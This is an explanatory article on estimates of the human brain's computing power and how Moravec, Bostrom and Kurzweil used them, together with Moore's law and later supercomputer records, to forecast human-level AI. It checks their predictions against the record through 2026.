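# Brain-scale computing, forecasts of human-level AI, and what such systems would be worth

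## The claim and the quantities it compares

Since at least the 1950s, researchers have tried to measure the human brain and the digital computer on a common scale. Forecasters who use this comparison estimate how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does, then use the rate at which computers are improving to estimate when a machine will reach that level. Many treat that date as a guide to the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work a human can. Some also estimate what such a system would add to the economy. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

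The argument has four steps:

1. It is possible to express the brain's work as a quantity of computation.
2. Machines will soon exceed that quantity.
3. Human-level AI will follow.
4. Its economic value will be very large.

Each step can be right even if the next one is wrong. A forecaster may correctly estimate the brain's computing power but be wrong about when machines will match it, if progress in chips stalls first. A machine may have enough computing power for human-level AI but lack the software. A program that matched people at every desk job could still add only modestly to output if it cost more to run than a person's wage, or if the economy were short of something the program could not supply.

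Kurzweil states the later steps with little hesitation. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, he expected computers to "match and then quickly exceed" people wherever people are still ahead, and he credited AI with already speeding up cures, increases in crop yields and other gains in productivity. Dettmers (2015), in *brain vs deep learning singularity*, describes Kurzweil's method as extending the exponential growth of computing power and comparing the result with an estimate for the brain. Kurzweil grants that software matters too.

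Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that the estimates in the first step require only that a computer could do the same tasks as the brain with enough arithmetic, not that the brain itself performs arithmetic. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's. Whether the machine would be conscious is a separate question. Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer could perform all such tasks in principle. Most scientists agree, though a few writers, including the physicist Roger Penrose, do not.

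### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. The human brain contains roughly 100 billion of them (a careful count gives 86 billion). Each has branches, called dendrites, that pick up signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, called the axon, that carries its own signal away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down the axon to its synapses, the places where it meets other cells. There the spike can release a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron.

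Neuroscientists often sum up the size and direction of that nudge in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the activity of the two cells, and these changes are a large part of what researchers mean by learning in the brain. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely modelled on this arrangement. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer to other units. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Programmers let an algorithm set the parameters. They run the network on many examples, and after each batch the algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the output.

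A network's parameters are only roughly like a brain's synapses, though people often compare their numbers. A synapse keeps changing over several timescales at once, whereas most networks' parameters stay fixed after training. Neurons also influence one another through chemicals that drift past many cells and through direct electrical contacts, neither of which a single weight captures. A network that processes images may also apply the same parameter at thousands of places in one picture, which no single synapse does.

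### Speed and total

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. A computer's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, and multiplying that speed by the running time gives the total amount of work in FLOP.

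Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) calculates that it can perform at most 989 × 10¹² × 3,600, or about 3.56 × 10¹⁸, FLOP in an hour. A chip a tenth as fast would take ten hours to perform the same number. These are upper limits because rated speeds assume a perfectly balanced workload. Real programs reach only a fraction of the rated speed, and *Transformative AI and Compute* calls this fraction the utilization.

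Writers use "flops" for both speeds and totals, and confusing the two can make a result wrong by a factor of many millions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, asked people to stop using the word for this reason, and the discussion beneath it included an example. Someone had compared the brain with the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, apparently using "flops" for a speed in one place and a total in the other. The discussion used round numbers of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and 10²³ FLOP for the training. Dividing the training total by the brain's speed gives 10⁸ seconds, so a brain of that speed would do the same amount of computation in a little over three years. If the total is misread as a speed, GPT-3 appears to have needed the computing speed of a hundred million brains, and a machine 100,000 times faster than the fastest supercomputer of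 the time.

Some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, so published figures for the same computation can differ by a factor of two. This hardly matters for brain estimates, which differ from one another by factors of thousands or more.

### Three ways to be as big as a brain

A claim that a machine has reached the scale of the brain may refer to its operations per second, its number of connections, or the total computation used to train it. A machine can surpass the brain on one of these measures and be far behind on another.

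The number of operations a computer performs per second helps determine whether it could run a finished program of the right kind as fast as a human thinks. The number of connections is more relevant to how much the system can store. The two are linked only through the rate at which the system uses each connection. In an artificial network, each use of a weight takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. If two networks have 10¹⁴ connections each, and one uses every connection once a second while the other uses every connection a hundred times a second, the first runs at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the second at 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, even though their connection counts are the same. Holloway's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a guide for general readers, nonetheless offers the size of neural networks as one way to compare their computational power with the brain's.

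A fast computer also needs enough memory. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. FLOP/s estimates for the brain assume that a computer has enough memory and enough wiring to move data around, so one that reaches the estimated FLOP/s may still be unable to perform the brain's tasks.

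The total computation used for learning is a different kind of quantity. Training compute is all the FLOP that go into producing a network, and inference compute is what it takes to run the network afterwards. ResNet-152, a network that labels photographs, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image. Training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, played nearly five million games against itself during training. Hardware that can run a system may therefore be far from enough to train it. Once a network is trained, though, the same amount of computation can run it many times. For ResNet-152, it would be enough to label a billion photographs.

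This is a more exact form of the oldest objection to brain-based forecasts, that hardware is useless without software. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. A forecast that counts training compute therefore begins to account for the software, which a comparison of running speeds alone leaves out. It is harder to decide what to count as the brain's training. A child's upbringing is one candidate, but the child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

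### Enough and required

Nobody can yet derive from theory the minimum computation needed for human-level performance, and forecasters have only one working example, the human brain. Carlsmith likens them to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and can study only one existing bridge over the same river. That person could count the bricks in the old bridge or, if it is made of steel, estimate how many bricks would do the same job. If the answer is 100,000, the minimum is at most 100,000. The old bridge's builder may have used more material than necessary, so the person can't tell how much lower the minimum might be.

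If a task required 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nobody could automate it before machines of that speed existed, so the number would give an earliest possible date. A number that is merely sufficient gives neither an earliest nor a latest date, because a more efficient program might need far less, and the machines may exist for decades before anybody finds the program. The claim that human-level AI will follow once computers pass the brain therefore needs a further argument about how people will find it.

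Some tasks may be a partial exception. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. For those tasks, the computing power that is enough to match the brain would be close to the minimum required. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and it remains a conjecture.

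The brain doesn't have a computing power rating like a chip's, though people still ask for one. Carlsmith began his project thinking that "the computing power of the brain" might have an agreed meaning, and came to doubt it. Asking for the figure is like asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, because the answer depends on what you want to know.

You might want to know the fewest FLOP/s that could perform the brain's tasks by any method, which depends on limits of efficiency that nobody has worked out. Or you might want to know the FLOP/s needed to do the tasks the way the brain does them, and then you have to decide how close the copy must be. Simulating every molecule is presumably excessive. A program that kept only the division of labour between the two hemispheres, and did everything else as efficiently as possible, would hardly be a copy of a brain. No level of detail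 between these extremes is the obvious one to choose.

The same difficulty arises with machines that engineers understand completely. To reproduce how an old microprocessor plays *Donkey Kong*, they could simulate its transistors, its logic gates or its larger arithmetic circuits, and each approach would take a different amount of computation. The V100, an earlier Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but simulating it transistor by transistor would take far more. An estimate based on a detailed simulation of the brain could overstate the brain's useful computation for the same reason.

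The most relevant number for predicting dates would be the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems of this kind will use, but that depends on research nobody has done yet. Carlsmith asks the more modest question of how many FLOP/s would be enough, and "brain-compute estimate" is best read as an answer to that question.

### Moore's law and computing power per dollar

The expectation that machines will pass the brain rests largely on Moore's law, which is a regularity in the history of an industry, not a law of nature. Gordon Moore set it out in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), when he was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He observed that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component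 was about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

Moore had extrapolated from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years. By then chip makers were starting to treat the forecast as a target and planning their work to keep up with it, which helped make it true.

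Moore's law concerns the number of components, while a comparison with the brain requires a measure of speed. The distinction made little difference for a long time because, as Moore noted in 1965, shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit of area. Denser chips were therefore also faster, until this relation broke down around 2005. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, saw that component counts and speed might diverge, since engineers could find ways to increase computing power other than making transistors smaller. He also complained that nobody could say which doubling time the law specified. Over ten years, computing power grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every twelve months, about 100-fold if it doubles every eighteen months, and only 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

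Bostrom therefore proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. This suits the question better because a brain does much of its work in parallel. Many moderately fast chips working together may serve as well as one very fast chip, so what counts is how many a buyer can afford. The restated trend can also survive a change of technology, as computing did when it moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors. Even so, Bostrom did not think the law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

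A forecast based on computing power per dollar also needs a stated budget. A buyer with a million dollars can afford a thousand times the computing power of a buyer with a thousand dollars, and a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. On the same trend and with the same estimate for the brain, the richer buyer can afford a brain's worth of computing about ten years earlier if the doubling time is one year, and about twenty years earlier if it is two.

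## The first dated forecasts: Moravec and Bostrom, 1976 to 2008

Hans Moravec's forecasts began with his work as a student at Stanford in the 1970s, when he was writing programs to steer a robot vehicle around obstacles with a television camera. The computer needed several minutes to process each picture. Moravec explained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that a change to the program often made a noticeable difference only after tens of pictures, so it could take hours to find out whether an idea worked. Ideas that would slow the program by another factor of 10 or 100 were hardly worth trying. He blamed the computers, which he thought were 100,000 to a million times too slow at seeing, hearing and the other things people do naturally.

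### A millionfold gap

The figure came from *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay Moravec (1976) had written two years earlier. He compared the brain with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, and got roughly the same answer by two methods.

Moravec based his first estimate on vision. He estimated that the brain's visual tissue is about a thousand times as thick as a layer that performs one simple operation on an image, such as picking out edges. The eye handles about ten images a second, each of about a million points, so the visual system performs about 10,000 of these whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one of them, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He then divided this figure by about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

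His second method compared how quickly each system could change its state. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. That gives 4 × 10¹³ bits a second, which he put at about a million times the maximum rate of a PDP-10.

Moravec expected engineers to close the gap in ten years. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought cheap microprocessors would make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976 a million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers, each nearly as powerful as a PDP-10. On his forecast, the same sum would buy the equivalent of a million of them by 1986.

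Moravec's adviser was John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered this as the standard view at the time. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that current ideas might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, though he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

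McCarthy also used Moravec's numbers to argue that slow computers were not the only obstacle. If the visual system applies a thousand operations to each image, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds per operation, then the computer should be able to match the visual system's work on one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. A newer model would need about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, researchers could already have demonstrated human-quality vision, though very slowly. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and McCarthy called this simply false.

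This objection is strong against the claim that the programs existed and only lacked a fast enough machine, but weaker against Moravec's other claim, that fast machines help people find the programs. At nine hours a picture, a finished program can still be demonstrated, but developing one by trial and error is hopeless. Moravec compared AI with aviation, where builders with powerful engines got crude aircraft into the air first and refined the aerodynamics later.

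### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec redid the estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988) and revised it again ten years later. Both versions start from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends its output through about a million nerve fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs could already detect edges and movement, so Moravec could use the retina to estimate how many computer instructions match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue.

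Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in full. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes a million such detections for each image and processes about ten images a second:

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec wrote this as 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scaled the figure up to 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. An instruction, which is one step of a program, differs from a floating-point operation, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

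The weak point is the multiplication by 100,000. In his 1988 book, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons tend to be much larger in the brain than in the retina. In 1998 he put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so the old method would have given 10¹². Using volume instead of cell count therefore raises the estimate a hundredfold, and he had no independent evidence that computation grows in proportion to either. The volume ratio is also uncertain, because he described the retina as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times as large but not necessarily 100,000 times.

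Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second comes to 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce the combined behavior of groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each cell.

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate. The first used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue's chess play was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the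 estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were ten times as powerful as Moravec estimated, the fraction would be a three-hundredth, which sounds just as plausible.

He also checked his estimate against memory. Throughout the history of computing, machines had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could perform per second. The brain has the same ratio if each of its 10¹⁴ synapses stores one byte. But he assumed the figure of one byte per synapse, and he noted that special-purpose machines often depart from the ratio.

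By 2000 Moravec was more cautious about the step from retina to brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Carlsmith revisited the extrapolation in 2020 with newer models of the retina.

### How the dates moved

Moravec's 2004 account covers a quarter of a century of his forecasts. In the 1974 version, he imagined an Apollo-scale national project to connect a million of Intel's new microprocessors. When no such project came, he assumed a smaller budget and a later date.

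| Forecast made | Brain estimate (operations a second) | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976 | 10¹² (a million PDP-10s) | A million dollars' worth of processors | About 1986 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
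| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |

Between 1976 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold and cut the budget for matching it a thousandfold, so his later forecast requires 100,000 times as much computing per dollar. That is about 17 doublings, or 25 to 33 years if each takes 18 months to two years. These two changes account for most of the shift in his forecast date from 1986 to the 2020s. Much of the rest comes from his optimism in 1976 about how fast prices would fall. He expected a thousandfold improvement in ten years, which requires a doubling every year, but by his own later figures computers were doubling in capacity every two years at the time.

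Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no point in using one to do what any person could do when physicists needed it for calculations that nobody could do by hand.

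### Why AI had stalled

Moravec forecast human-level machines within a few decades, so he had to explain why the previous few had produced so little. He attributed this to the computers AI researchers had used. From 1960 to 1990, the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

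The main cause was money, because AI researchers bought cheaper computers as prices fell. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces the decline from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, which defence budgets paid for after the launch of Sputnik, to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each delivered about the same computing power. Once researchers were using personal computers, prices had little further to fall and power began to rise instead, reaching 10 MIPS in 1993 and more than 100 MIPS in 1997. Programs started to read printed text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country.

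Chess was his main exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. In forty years the programs went from terrible to world champion, and the number of move sequences they could examine rose about ten-millionfold.

This is good evidence that slow computers held AI back, though other things may have too. Chess suits a machine that can search enormous numbers of positions, and few other tasks benefit from search so directly. Speech recognition had improved through learning from data as well as through faster chips. Sphinx II, one of Moravec's examples, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. He thought learning would matter more as computers grew more powerful, because powerful programs have too many settings for programmers to adjust by hand.

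He also expected training to move to large central computers. Manufacturers would train a program on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, then copy the result into every robot they sold. Companies now develop and sell AI models in much this way. Yet he forecast only when a cheap machine could run the finished program, and did not account for the more powerful machines used to train it.

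### Bostrom's two bounds

Nick Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, including science and social skills. His paper of 1998 sets out a case that it could arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He began with hardware and estimated the brain's computation from its connections:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

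Bostrom gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations a second, without explaining why one bit of signal should count as one operation. He treated the figure as an upper bound because the brain seems to contain a lot of redundancy. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. A program could presumably do the work of a whole group with less computation. In a note he added that finer timing might raise the figure tenfold, but he thought his other inputs were already too high.

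Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower bound. He thought the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was if anything more redundant than the retina, because evolution had probably had more opportunity to optimise a basic function such as edge detection than higher thought. This would answer the objection that the retina is a misleading sample because it is unusually redundant and a program can therefore replace it with little computation.

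The fastest computer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom projected this speed forward using doubling times of 12 and 18 months. Readers can redo his calculation by dividing each target by 1.5 × 10¹² and counting the doublings needed to reach that ratio.

| Target (operations a second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
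|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | (not given separately) |

Bostrom's dates for the lower bound are about right. His dates for the upper bound are a year or two late for 10¹⁷ but fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷ exactly, so he probably calculated with the full product and rounded it only in the text. This error is small next to the thousandfold gap between his bounds, which moves the forecast by ten or fifteen years.

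These dates are for the world's best supercomputers. Bostrom allowed up to another ten years before AI researchers could use machines of the same speed. Moravec used the same 10¹⁴ figure but arrived at the 2020s, because he was forecasting when that much computing power would cost $1,000.

### Copying the brain's way of learning

Bostrom knew that fast hardware would not be enough. Systems such as Cyc, whose team had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules by hand, seemed unlikely to persuade a sceptic. He proposed copying the way a brain learns. Researchers would also need the brain's learning rules, a suitable starting structure for the network, and a supply of experience, which cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already provide.

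The starting structure worried him more. If each human ability depended on its own elaborate inborn circuit, neuroscientists would have to map them all, which might take a very long time. His main argument against the need for such circuits was the plasticity of the cortex. After scientists rerouted the visual input of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that area came to respond to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Children often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over the lost functions. The cortex also has similar layers and cell types across regions and even across species.

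Bostrom inferred from this that the adult cortex gets most of its specialised structure from experience, mainly through a few general learning rules, perhaps only two or three. He acknowledged that some older parts of the brain are less flexible. People who lose the hippocampus, for example, can no longer form memories of new facts and events, and no other region takes over that function.

One objection is that some whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but no comparable language. Bostrom replied that a fairly simple change probably set humans apart, because too little time had passed since they split from other apes for evolution to add much new detail to the genes.

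Plasticity is good evidence that researchers would have less innate structure to copy than they might fear, but it doesn't show what the learning rules are. Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. He called this a wild guess and supported it mainly by noting that computational neuroscience had barely existed fifteen years before he wrote.

Bostrom had little confidence in backpropagation, the learning method engineers were already using, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to find which way to shift each weight. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time tended to rise dramatically as networks grew. It also had to be given the correct output, and he couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Real neurons don't appear to learn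 this way either. He preferred Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons changes according to their joint activity, though he granted that nobody had shown it could account for everything people learn.

### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, because AI systems would help to build better ones. He argued that this would happen even if the software never improved, since the same program would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast. After a few such upgrades it would be a "weak superintelligence", with the abilities of a human mind but much greater speed. Funding would also rise, because each improvement would be worth much more than before. Once one system had mastered a field, engineers could copy its weights to the others, which could then skip the training.

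The point about copying has held up best, since engineers can duplicate a trained network exactly, which nobody can do with a human expert. The argument from faster hardware depends on chips continuing to improve after the first human-level system appears. Bostrom had said that Moore's law was not much of a guide beyond about 2012, yet by his own upper bound the hardware might not arrive until 2024. His reasoning makes a rapid advance plausible, but he did not say how many years it would take.

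He did not expect anyone to voluntarily stop working towards superintelligence, because every step would be profitable and armed forces would want it too. Even if policymakers could not be sure that such machines would be harmless, he thought people would probably build them.

### What came true

Bostrom kept adding postscripts to the paper. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, past Moravec's estimate and within the window of 2004 to 2008. He also mentioned Blue Brain, a new project to simulate a small column of cortex in much greater biological detail. Simulating the whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 200 times his upper bound of 10¹⁷. That bound therefore applied only to simulations that treat neurons as fairly simple units.

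The first supercomputer past 10¹⁷ was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. TOP500 (2018), which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, listed it at 1.22 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in June 2018. The previous leader had reached 9.3 × 10¹⁶, according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018). Summit arrived almost exactly halfway between 2014 and 2022, the dates Bostrom's figures give for 10¹⁷. In June 2026, TOP500 (2026) ranked a Chinese machine, LineShine, first at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly nine times the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Twenty-five machines on that list ran at 10¹⁷ or faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

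| Date | Fastest machine | Speed (operations a second) | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | Bostrom's starting point | 1.5 × 10¹² | |
| October 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 13 months |
| June 2018 | Summit | 1.22 × 10¹⁷ | 17 months |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 23 months |

The hardware forecast was good, and Bostrom was right to distrust the trend beyond about fifteen years. The doubling time stayed within his range of 12 to 18 months until 2018 and has since been longer. Moravec's deadline for a $1,000 machine is the end of the 2020s.

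Human-level AI did not follow on the same schedule. Bostrom had allowed up to a decade for researchers to gain access to machines of 10¹⁴ operations a second. Counting from Blue Gene/L, that decade ended in 2015, and no human-level system existed then. In his postscripts of 2005 and 2008 he reported no major breakthrough towards general AI. In 2008 he also explained that by outlining "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, he had not meant to deny that there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2033 at less than 50%.

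Both men were also wrong about where the software would come from. Moravec expected engineers to develop commercial robots in stages that repeated the evolution of animals, starting perhaps by 2010 with a robot that had the brainpower of a lizard and could do almost any simple chore. No such robot was on sale in 2010. Bostrom expected neuroscientists to find the brain's learning rules, but they had not done so by 2012, and AI researchers made rapid progress without them.

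They used backpropagation, the method Bostrom doubted. With much faster chips, it worked on networks vastly larger than a few thousand neurons. Detailed feedback also turned out to be easier to provide than he feared, at least for language. When a network is trained to predict the next word of a text, the word that actually comes next is the correct answer, so ordinary writing provides the feedback. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way. Bostrom was right to bet on learning over hand-written rules, and Moravec was right that researchers would get much further with faster machines. But McCarthy also had a point, because the fastest computer in the world passed Moravec's estimate in 2005 and researchers still had to find out what to run on it.

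## Kurzweil's forecasts and their record, 1999 to 2026

Bostrom did not trust Moore's law beyond about fifteen years, but Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for machines that read text aloud and recognise speech, extrapolated the growth of computing power through the whole twenty-first century. In 1999 he predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029, and he has kept to that date. His main reason is the "law of accelerating returns", a theory he applied to computers, other technologies and even biological evolution in an essay of the same name (Kurzweil, 2001).

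### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calculated how many instructions per second 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers each delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his plot curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

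Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, has a newer chart that runs from 1939 to 2023. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his short summary of the book, gives the two ends of the trend as 0.000007 calculations a second per dollar in 1939 and half a trillion in 2023. That is about 56 doublings in 84 years, or one every 18 months.

Kurzweil attributes the exponential growth of computing to feedback. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so better computers speed up further improvement. Progress in any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it reaches its limits. As one technology nears its limits, researchers put more effort into finding a replacement. Kurzweil counts five computing technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.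 He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. He found similar exponential growth in DNA sequencing, communications and brain scanning.

He also put the argument into equations. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W everything engineers know about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that engineers gain knowledge at a rate proportional to V:

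V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. He then adds total spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = bNV. Now the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. (The solution he prints is slightly wrong, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the correct solution does behave as he wants.)

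The weak point is the assumption that doubling computing power doubles the rate of discovery. If each doubling raised that rate by only 80%, because the easy improvements come first, the doubling time would keep getting longer if spending did not rise. Even if spending rose exponentially, growth would settle at a steady exponential rate and stop accelerating. Kurzweil chose his assumption because it fits the twentieth-century curve, and he offers no separate measurement of how fast computing power produces knowledge.

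The expectation that new technologies will keep replacing old ones is also an extrapolation. The chart shows four such changes in a century, but it does not guarantee another. Kurzweil addressed the standard comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiply exponentially until they run out of food. He argued that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity, and that computing would not approach its physical limits this century.

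### Did the growth speed up?

In 2001 Kurzweil published a formula for the computing power that $1,000 would buy in any year. His later figures provide a check on it. In his 2024 book he says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. Dividing half a trillion by 11,200 gives the value for 2005.

| Year | Formula of 2001 (calculations a second per $1,000) | Kurzweil's 2024 figures |
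|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹, if the recent rate continues |

The formula was almost exactly right for 2005 and about twenty times too high for 2023. Adjusting for inflation between the two sets of figures changes this by less than a factor of two. The formula missed because growth stopped accelerating. Under the formula, the doubling time should have fallen from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. The actual rise of 11,200 times in 18 years means a doubling every 16 months, which is also the figure Kurzweil now gives.

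Exponential growth at that pace for so long is still remarkable. It supports his claim that prices would keep falling after the ordinary shrinking of transistors ended, but not his claim of a second exponential. The difference between a single and a double exponential was small over twenty years, but by 2045 it amounts to a factor of about 50,000.

### A brain for $1,000

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation from its connections, much as Bostrom had:

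10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶

This is about a twelfth of Bostrom's upper bound and 200 times Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil thought it conservatively high, and he used about half as much in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructed the book's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). The reconstruction puts his total for all living people at 10²⁶, or 10¹⁶ each for ten billion people.

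Kurzweil had some evidence for an even lower estimate. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), which presents both men's arguments about a bet described below, he cited the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions of the brain's hearing system. Once researchers understood what a region did, a program could do the same job with about a thousandth of the computation its neurons could in theory perform. Applied to the whole brain, that would cut 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹³, below even Moravec's figure. But hearing is among the brain's best understood functions, and there may be less to save elsewhere.

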